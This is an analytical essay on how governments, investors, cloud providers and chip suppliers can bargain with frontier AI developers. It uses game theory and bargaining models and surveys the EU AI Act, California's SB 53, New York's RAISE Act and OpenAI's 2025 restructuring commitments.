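# The leverage of governments, investors and compute suppliers over frontier AI developers

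## Who can refuse a frontier AI developer something it needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The few companies that do this need legal permission to operate, specialised chips, data centres to run the chips in, and very large sums of money. Governments, suppliers and investors provide these things, and each can refuse or attach conditions. What they could gain by doing so, and for how long, is a pressing question in December 2026, because some people who study AI expect that a developer with sufficiently advanced systems would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

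### The developers and what they depend on

The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much compute five frontier developers use, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity for training and running models. Its median estimates for the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, were about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, owned by SpaceX). The error bars are wide (DeepMind's run from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the growth is clearer. OpenAI's compute rose roughly seventeenfold in two years, and a supplier's refusal to deliver would quickly affect a company growing at that rate.

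Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

The five developers differ in how much they have to buy from others. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips and can fund AI from long-established businesses. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in TPUs, which it designs itself. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little hardware. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Both also raise their money from outside investors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports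 that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. OpenAI still relies on private investors.

The division is not clean. Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed deals to rent cloud capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly want their own hardware. Google designs its TPUs but depends on other firms to fabricate them. A parent company that spends more than it earns also needs lenders. SpaceXAI fits neither group, because its parent owns large data centres but went public in 2026 and rents some of its capacity to competitors Anthropic and Google. Musk is thus supplying compute to a company that he admitted in July 2026 was the AI front-runner (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

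### What each outsider controls

Governments can refuse or impose the widest range of things. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a continuum from reporting duties and model evaluations, through conditional permission for training runs and releases, to dependence on defence contracts and state-directed capacity, and finally to formal seizure. For the United States, the essay predicts private ownership under growing state direction, and the US government's restrictions on an Anthropic model in 2026 fit that prediction. Beijing has more coercive power over its companies, but a takeover there could reduce a laboratory's value by driving away researchers and slowing their work.

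Chip makers' leverage comes from the physical nature of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold and anyone with access can count. Large clusters of chips also draw so much power that others can detect them. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication, and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits.

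Five very large American data-centre companies, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. All except Meta are major sellers of cloud capacity. Cloud companies can also learn things about their customers that officials cannot. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted the US government to the suspected weakness that led to the 2026 restrictions, which is why The Cairo Review suggests that such companies may become something like regulators.

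Shareholders and lenders both supply money but have different powers. A shareholder may have a vote and can decline to buy more shares. A lender has no vote, but can require the borrower to make promises in the loan agreement and declare a default if the borrower breaks them.

| Outsider | What it can refuse or impose | Developers most exposed | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, through permission | Permits, export licences, approvals, orders to delay or stop a model | All of them | Courts, legislatures, fear of falling behind other states |
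| Governments, as customers | Procurement contracts, access to classified work | Those with large government sales | Officials' own reliance on the models |
| Governments, by force | Compulsory powers and, at the extreme, seizure | All companies within reach of the state | Legal obstacles, loss of key staff |
| Chip makers and their suppliers | Chips, fabrication, lithography machines | All of them; Google less so for chip design | Lost sales |
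| Cloud companies | Data-centre capacity, hosting | Anthropic and OpenAI | Lost revenue, rival clouds with room to spare |
| Shareholders | New capital, votes where the shares carry them | Anthropic and OpenAI | Scattered holdings, insiders' voting control |
| Lenders | Credit, and the terms attached to it | Any developer that builds with borrowed money | Other lenders willing to step in |

### Lever, leverage and decisive capability

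A lever is something specific that an outsider can withhold from a developer or impose on it, such as an export licence, a shipment of chips or an instalment of funding. Leverage is the concessions the holder can win with a lever, given how much using it would harm each side. A holder can easily have a strong lever but little leverage. For example, a cloud company might be able to switch off half of a developer's chips tomorrow, but the threat may win nothing if the developer is also its largest customer and three competitors have spare capacity.

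Decisive capability is an AI lead large enough that its holder could ignore or overpower everyone else. A developer that reached it might keep buying chips and obeying regulators, but only as long as doing so suited the company.

The idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a 2017 critique of the book). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) instead defines it as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. This definition is more useful for analysing bargaining, because refusing a developer something gives no leverage if the developer can counter the refusal. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative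 to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. For states, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would put rivals at the holder's mercy, from AI-enabled weapons that give sweeping advantages but leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

Decisive capability is a somewhat weaker condition than the one Bostrom's term describes, because a company could be able to ignore everyone outside it without being able to rule them. It is still hard to reach, since "everyone outside" includes governments with police and armies. A developer might stop needing its investors and cloud suppliers long before it could defy a court order.

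### The argument from lost bargaining power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) disputes the view that decisions about whom very advanced AI should serve, and who should share in what it produces, can wait until the technology exists. The argument for waiting is that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) cannot be controlled, these questions will not matter, and if people can control it, they can ask it for help with them. The paper accepts this argument for some problems. For example, there is little point in a huge manual search for new drugs now if AI will soon search far faster.

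The paper argues that delaying decisions about how to divide power changes their outcome. The United States and China could each prefer an agreement to share power while neither knows which of them will lead, because most people would take a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources over a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one side has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. Bostrom had similarly argued that collaboration on AI should start early, while the parties do not know who will benefit most, according to the summary of his chapter in *Superintelligence 28*.

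Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) puts numbers on this. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of a decisive advantage, the winner will control 10,000 units of resources, and the loser will keep 1. Suppose also that each values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth

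½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100,

the same as a certain 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000. As the odds tilt, the stronger side's gamble gains value, and above a chance of about 92 percent it would reject the even split. It might still accept a more lopsided deal, but the joint gain from any deal shrinks towards nothing as the outcome becomes certain.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties are cautious about risk. A party that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and would have no reason to sign for 5,000. No one knows whether the head of an AI company, or its shareholders, are as cautious as the example assumes.

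The example concerns two powers that might each win, though Forethought says the reasoning could extend to companies. A chip maker or a pension fund, by contrast, has no prospect of winning and bargains only because the developer needs something from it, so its leverage can run out even while the race stays open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of machine-learning researchers, who have great influence now through their choice of employer but would lose most of it once AI could do their research. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar danger for whole societies, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

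If the argument is right, those who put off deciding whom AI should serve may also lose their say in the decision. People disagree about how long they have. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could be decisive if takeoff is fast enough.

Forethought acknowledges a serious drawback to making binding deals early, which is that people make them before they understand what they are trading. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. I think this is a reason to use early leverage mainly to secure a part in later decisions, with dates for review, rather than to settle those decisions in advance.

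### The case that power stays spread

All of this assumes that someone gets far enough ahead, which many writers doubt. *Don't Fear the Reaper* reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning as a series of steps: machine intelligence is easy to improve, so a self-improving system will set off a rapidly accelerating rise in intelligence; that rise will bring a decisive advantage; and the advantage will determine everyone's fate. The conclusion depends on every step, and if each improvement turns out to be harder than the last, the acceleration may never come.

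Even a superintelligent system might not be decisive. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough, because competitors keep developing their own strengths and knowledge spreads between research teams. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. To gain one, it would have to undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Those rivals would also have time to react. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, some leaders might take preventive action against a looming monopoly, which would keep power spread among several states, but not peacefully.

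A company is also subject to the laws of the country it operates in. In the online discussion of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would take over the world's. The same discussion included a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in November 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. By the same crude arithmetic, a company of that size would need a rise of a little over a hundredfold. Christiano's point about confiscation does not depend on how large a rise is needed.

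The present distribution of power also favours the sceptics. Parekh finds Anthropic and OpenAI nearly level on model scores, and both worth well over a trillion dollars. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. All the leading frontier laboratories together probably had under half, though their share may grow. These figures suggest that nobody is close to being able to ignore everyone else, but they are a weaker guide to what would follow a sudden jump in capability. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, so much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how abrupt the change will be.

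Even if power stays spread among several developers, some outsiders could lose their leverage. If four evenly matched developers each had their own chips and ample profits, cloud suppliers would have little to threaten them with. Governments would probably keep their leverage, but lenders and minority shareholders might not. But an outsider that expects to keep its leverage can wait for better information, and gains little from forcing through terms that nobody yet understands.

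### The order of the work

A minister, a fund manager or a cloud executive has to act without knowing which of these views is right. They should first assess their leverage: how much a refusal would hurt the developer, how much it would hurt them, and whether the developer believes the threat. They should then estimate how much time they have, which depends on how long they need to make the refusal hurt and how soon the developer could find a substitute or stop needing one. Only then should they choose their demands, since weak or short-lived leverage will not secure many. They must write those demands into a law or a contract precisely enough that an outsider could tell when the developer had broken them. Making the demands last is the hardest part, because the developer may later be strong enough to break its promise without consequence, and by then the original threat will be useless.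 Any means of enforcement that can outlast the leverage therefore has to be in place while the threat still works.

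## How to estimate what a threat is worth and how long it lasts

The holder of a lever over a developer can roughly estimate their leverage from three quantities. D, the developer's loss if the holder uses the lever, is the value the developer would lose each month times its replacement time (how long it needs to find a substitute), minus whatever its reserves, such as spare chips, would cover. C is the holder's own cost, such as the rent a cloud company gives up when it cuts off a tenant. The third quantity, p, is the probability that the action holds up in court and in politics. An export order that a judge would probably suspend has a low p, even if it would do enormous damage once in force.

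### From a threat to a concession

Suppose the holder demands a concession by which the developer loses x and the holder gains x. If they fail to agree and the holder goes ahead with the threat, the developer expects to lose pD and the holder loses C. Compared with that outcome, a deal leaves the developer better off by pD − x and the holder better off by x + C. Both are better off with any concession between zero and pD, so self-interest alone does not determine x.

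The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining as a two-person game and proposed what became the standard solution, in which the parties settle where the product of their gains is largest. This is the only rule under which the settlement wastes nothing, treats identically placed parties alike, does not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and stays the same if options nobody would have chosen disappear. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) showed that one can derive a solution either from axioms or from a model of the negotiation itself.

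Here the product is

(pD − x)(x + C) = pDC + (pD − C)x − x².

If pD is larger than C, this rises at first as x grows from zero, and then falls. Its slope is pD − C − 2x, and it peaks where the slope is zero:

x = (pD − C)/2.

At that point each side is better off by (pD + C)/2, half the combined cost of a fight. A dollar of cost to the holder weakens its position as much as a dollar of expected loss to the developer strengthens it. If pD is smaller than C, the formula gives a negative number, which means the holder would have to pay to get out of its own threat. The holder then wins no concession and would do better not to make the threat.

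### An invented example

A cloud company rents chips to a developer that would lose $2bn a month without them. The developer has no reserves and would need six months to replace the capacity, so D is $12bn. Cutting the developer off would cost the cloud company $3bn, and the cutoff would have a 0.8 chance of standing. The developer's expected loss is 0.8 × 12 = $9.6bn, and x = (9.6 − 3)/2 = $3.3bn.

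The developer then signs a contract with a second supplier, which could take over the work within two months. D falls to $4bn, the expected loss to $3.2bn, and x to $0.1bn. The table shows the steps in between.

| Replacement time | Developer's loss (D) | Expected loss (pD) | Concession (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $12bn | $9.6bn | $3.3bn |
| 4 months | $8bn | $6.4bn | $1.7bn |
| 3 months | $6bn | $4.8bn | $0.9bn |
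| 2 months | $4bn | $3.2bn | $0.1bn |
| 1 month | $2bn | $1.6bn | none |

The second contract reduced the developer's loss by two thirds and the concession by 97 percent. A cut-off would still cost the developer $4bn, but the cloud company can get almost nothing for threatening one. Leverage can collapse while dependence is still considerable, because a threat has bargaining value only to the extent that the expected loss exceeds the holder's own cost. In this example, the threat has no bargaining value if replacement takes less than about 1.9 months.

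The same arithmetic shows roughly how long leverage will last. Each month the developer cuts from its replacement time reduces the concession by $0.8bn. If it cuts one month every quarter, a threat worth $3.3bn today will be worth nothing in about a year. An ultimatum with a three-month deadline also reduces the concession, to $0.9bn, because the developer can start looking for a substitute at once and so faces three months without capacity instead of six.

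The example keeps C fixed, which may overstate the cloud company's leverage. A developer with a second supplier might leave for good after a cut-off, so the cloud company's cost could rise as the developer's loss falls.

### Where the formula misleads

Small errors in the estimates matter a lot. If p is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the original $3.3bn concession falls to $1.5bn, and if p is 0.25, it falls to zero. A holder should calculate x with both pessimistic and optimistic estimates, and be suspicious of any plan that works only with the optimistic ones.

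Many demands are also for something other than money. Allowing outside experts to test a model before the company uses it might cost a developer a few million dollars but be worth far more to the public. Even the $0.1bn of leverage left in the example could be enough to secure such testing. For such demands, x is best read as a guide to how costly a commitment the holder can reasonably expect.

More seriously, the formula assumes the holder would carry out the threat. Once the developer has refused, the holder loses C by using the lever and may gain nothing. If both sides know the holder would back down, x is zero, however large D is. The threat is believable if a law obliges the holder to act, if the holder would benefit from acting anyway, or if it would lose more than C by backing down.

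Backing down from a threat can damage the reputation of whoever made it. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why a government might choose a damaging war over a concession that would make it look weak to other states, and notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A regulator that oversees several developers has a similar reason to follow through with the first one that defies it. For a cloud company, reputation is mostly a reason not to follow through, since other customers who see it cut one off may start looking for a safer provider.

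The two sides may also disagree about the numbers, and talking does not necessarily help. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to sound resolute whether or not it meant to fight. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon concludes that a signal is informative only if sending it has a downside that a bluffer would be unwilling to accept. A cloud company could send such a signal by paying to reserve a replacement tenant before making its demand.

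Fearon also notes that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. A developer and whoever is threatening it can disagree about p in a similar way. If the developer's lawyers put p at 0.2, the developer expects to lose only $2.4bn and will refuse a demand for $3.3bn. This may lead to a fight that a demand for $2bn would have avoided.

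### Sunk investment and the obsolescing bargain

The formula describes a single moment. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host states, the economist Raymond Vernon studied how bargaining power moves over time. His theory of the "obsolescing bargain", which *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) places in the natural-resource industries, begins with a company deciding where to invest. The host offers generous terms because the company can choose between countries and has skills the host lacks. But once the company has dug a mine, it cannot take the mine elsewhere. In the summary given by *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), the company's assets become hostages, and the government can demand higher taxes or eventually take the assets over. Local firms may meanwhile learn to do the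 work, which makes the foreign company easier to replace.

The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s seemed to support Vernon's argument, but even then companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

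Outside mining and oil, the theory did much worse. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in tendency for the bargain to decay. Where technology kept changing, the bargain decayed very slowly, and the companies' power could even grow. Kobrin measured success by the share of the subsidiary that the foreign company owned, which only roughly indicates who got the better deal. Still, Eden and colleagues cite a study of car makers in Mexico that found a similar pattern. The government was strongest before the companies entered, when they wanted access to the market. The companies gained power once local suppliers and distributors depended on them.

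An AI developer that builds its own data centre is in much the same position as the mining company. It cannot move the building or the grid connection, so the local government can impose tougher conditions once the developer has spent the money. But a trained model is easy to copy, and researchers can leave. A government that seized the data centre would get chips that quickly go out of date, and might lose access to the next model. Because frontier AI technology changes so quickly, Kobrin's results are probably a better guide to it than the copper mines are. When ministries and local businesses build their work around a developer's models, the situation resembles the Mexican case, because each new use increases the harm a refusal would do to the government.

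Sunk investment (money that can't be recovered by selling or moving what it bought) can weaken an outsider as well as strengthen it. In Vernon's theory, the company pays and the outsider gains power. But when a cloud company builds a campus for one developer, the outsider pays and stands to lose if the developer leaves. An investor who has handed over its money is in a similar position, and any leverage it keeps comes mostly from money it has not yet paid. A developer that buys its own chips depends less on the companies that used to rent chips to it, but the government gains leverage because it can seize the chips.

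### The hold-up problem

The less the investment would be worth to someone else, the further power shifts. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, show this with a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day and pays $1,500 a day to run it. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere, so the owner receives $3,000 a day more than it would take to keep it where it is.

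Once the press is in place, the publisher can find an excuse to pay less. If nobody else nearby wants the press, its owner could lose the whole $3,000. If a second publisher would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down only to about that level, and the owner could lose $2,000. Economists use the term "hold-up" for this kind of pressure on a side that has already made an investment suited to a particular partner.

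The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper without a press starts losing money immediately, so a threat to remove the press is believable even if doing so would break the contract and a court might forbid it. This makes p harder to estimate for an AI developer, because a supplier's action can do much of its damage before a judge rules on it. Even a developer that would certainly win in court may be exposed for several weeks.

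Contracts can move the problem from one side to the other. In 1919 General Motors wanted Fisher Body, which made car bodies, to invest in specialised machinery. It agreed to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. That protected Fisher but left General Motors largely unable to switch suppliers. Demand for closed cars then grew quickly, General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. Klein and colleagues say this is why General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

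The theory fits the relationship between developers and cloud companies well. A developer that has adapted its software to one type of chip cannot move quickly, while a cloud company that has built a site to one tenant's specifications may struggle to find another tenant. Which of them can hold up the other depends largely on the market. When compute is scarce, the cloud company can re-let the site at nearly the same rent and the developer has trouble finding capacity elsewhere, so scarcity raises D and lowers C. A glut does the opposite, and could eliminate a supplier's leverage even if the developer does nothing.

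Klein and colleagues also predict how people respond to the risk. They pay for standby facilities that they would not otherwise need, they avoid investments that tie them to one partner, or they buy the asset outright. This may be part of the reason for OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported interest in owning hardware, though cost could also explain it. A holder that makes a threat, or merely looks ready to make one, gives the developer another reason to hurry. (The later section on cloud contracts covers the terms that speed this up or slow it down.)

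Most companies keep their promises without going to court because they want the next order. This works as long as the profit from future business is greater than the gain from cheating now. Klein and colleagues point out that it fails if everyone knows which deal will be the last. Neither side can rely on the other in that deal, so there is no future business to protect in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. A developer that expects to reach decisive capability may be able to foresee such a last deal, after which it would need nothing more from its suppliers.

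### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Two sides have what Fearon calls a commitment problem when both would prefer a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. In his example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been shot cannot retaliate.

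A similar difficulty arises when one side is gaining power. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining side would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising side dominates. The declining side may therefore attack while it still can.

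*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining fails for this reason when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In its model, two parties share a stream of benefits, and either can start a fight that secures it an expected share of the whole stream but destroys part of the total. The party that is weak now but about to become strong can offer everything available today and make a promise about the future, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could win by fighting later. If the offer and the credible part of the promise are together worth less than the other party could secure by fighting now, that party fights.

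Suppose two patient states dispute a territory and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. The declining state is sure to prefer war now if waiting would raise its rival's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy only a tenth of the value, a shift of about 11 points is enough. The speed of the shift also matters, because a shift spread over many periods may allow a deal in each one.

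Better information does not solve this kind of problem. Powell notes that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, which made war more likely. More accurate tests of AI capabilities could similarly convince a government that it has to act at once.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. The theory fits companies less well because, unlike states, they are subject to courts that can enforce their promises, as long as the state is stronger than the company and willing to act. For a developer well short of decisive capability, the commitment problem can therefore mostly be solved by writing an enforceable contract or law. The problem becomes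 severe if the developer could become too powerful for the courts to control, or if officials come to depend on its models so heavily that they no longer dare to enforce its commitments.

Private holders of leverage would also gain less from a fight than Powell's states would. A government that takes over a developer may secure lasting control, while a cloud company that withdraws its chips gains no share in the developer's future and only delays the developer until it finds other chips. Suppliers therefore have less reason to cut a developer off early than the theory suggests, and more reason to insist on getting what they want at the start.

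The invented example shows why. Suppose the developer agrees to concessions worth $3.3bn in three equal annual parts, and no court could enforce the later two. It delivers the first $1.1bn. By the time the next part is due, it has its second supplier, so the original threat is worth only $0.1bn. The holder may end up with little more than a third of what the developer promised, even if the developer was sincere when it signed. The later section on keeping commitments in force covers ways to prevent this.

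Powell's analysis also covers concessions that shift power, such as giving up territory that makes the other side stronger in the next dispute. Deliveries of chips to a frontier developer can do the same, because the developer can use the chips to train better models and use the income from those models to pay for its own data centres. A supplier that wants to keep its influence should therefore take into account the leverage it gives up with each delivery.

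## Laws and approvals a developer cannot do without

A developer can replace a cloud company, but if it wants to sell in Europe or keep its headquarters in California, it has to deal with the governments there. Those governments can also threaten it without losing much themselves. What they can get from a developer depends on what the law already lets officials do. As of December 2026, those powers range from fining a developer a few minutes' revenue to having its model taken off the market.

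### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations.

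These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

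The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for refusing to provide information or access to a model, so a developer can't count on a smaller fine by hiding a problem.

The threat of action under the Act can also lead to a lasting obligation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

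The AI Office has started cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 but prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

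The European Commission could take years to fine an AI developer, although a request for documents takes weeks. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. An AI developer also has the right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel a fine.

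### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the California and New York laws in detail. Both require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New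 York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Neither law gives officials the power to stop a dangerous model. California chose to require disclosure rather than limit what models can do (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice, arguing that AI changes too fast for officials to write good detailed rules now and that the law will produce evidence for better ones.

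New York requires something like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. Any developer can easily do this, but the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without a new statute. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

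The table sets the penalties against Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion.

| Law or arrangement | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue | From bill to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 11 days ($2.4bn) | 5 years 3 months, to the start of enforcement |
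| SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500m | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1m per violation | 6½ minutes | 1 year |
| RAISE Act | As SB 53, for models in New York | As SB 53, plus registration | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 6½ to 19 minutes | 22 months |
| Federal access to models | Developer agrees to take part | Access before release | None | None | No bill; executive order of June 2026 |

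A $1 million fine gives a developer almost no reason to do anything expensive, by the arithmetic of the previous section. Developers may still comply with SB 53 because breaking a safety law could put off customers and investors, but in that case the state would be relying more on publicity than on the fine.

### The federal position

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order also threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress has to pass a law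 overriding it (pre-emption), or a court has to strike it down.

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, frontier developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Another bill on frontier AI oversight, the FRONTIER Act, was pending in July, and by September members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

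The federal government sees some models before release, but only because developers agree to it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces how this came about. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring government review of such models, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

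A developer that refused to take part would not be breaking the law. It might still hesitate to refuse, because that same month the government used its export powers to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. (The next section covers such emergency orders.)

### The approval OpenAI needed in 2025

Two state attorneys general won far more from OpenAI in 2025 than any of these state laws require, because they could obstruct a restructuring that OpenAI wanted. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controlled the business, whose investors could earn only limited returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a more conventional company that the nonprofit would no longer control. SoftBank was leading an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

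A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over it. Either could have asked a court to block the restructuring as a misuse of charitable assets, though neither could simply veto it. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline.

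OpenAI made its first big concession in May 2025, when it announced after talks with both offices that the nonprofit would keep control. In October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI's main commitments were these:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
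- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board.
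- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI will stay in California.

The last commitment shows that OpenAI also had some leverage. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if the restructuring ran into trouble, though the company said it had no plans to leave.

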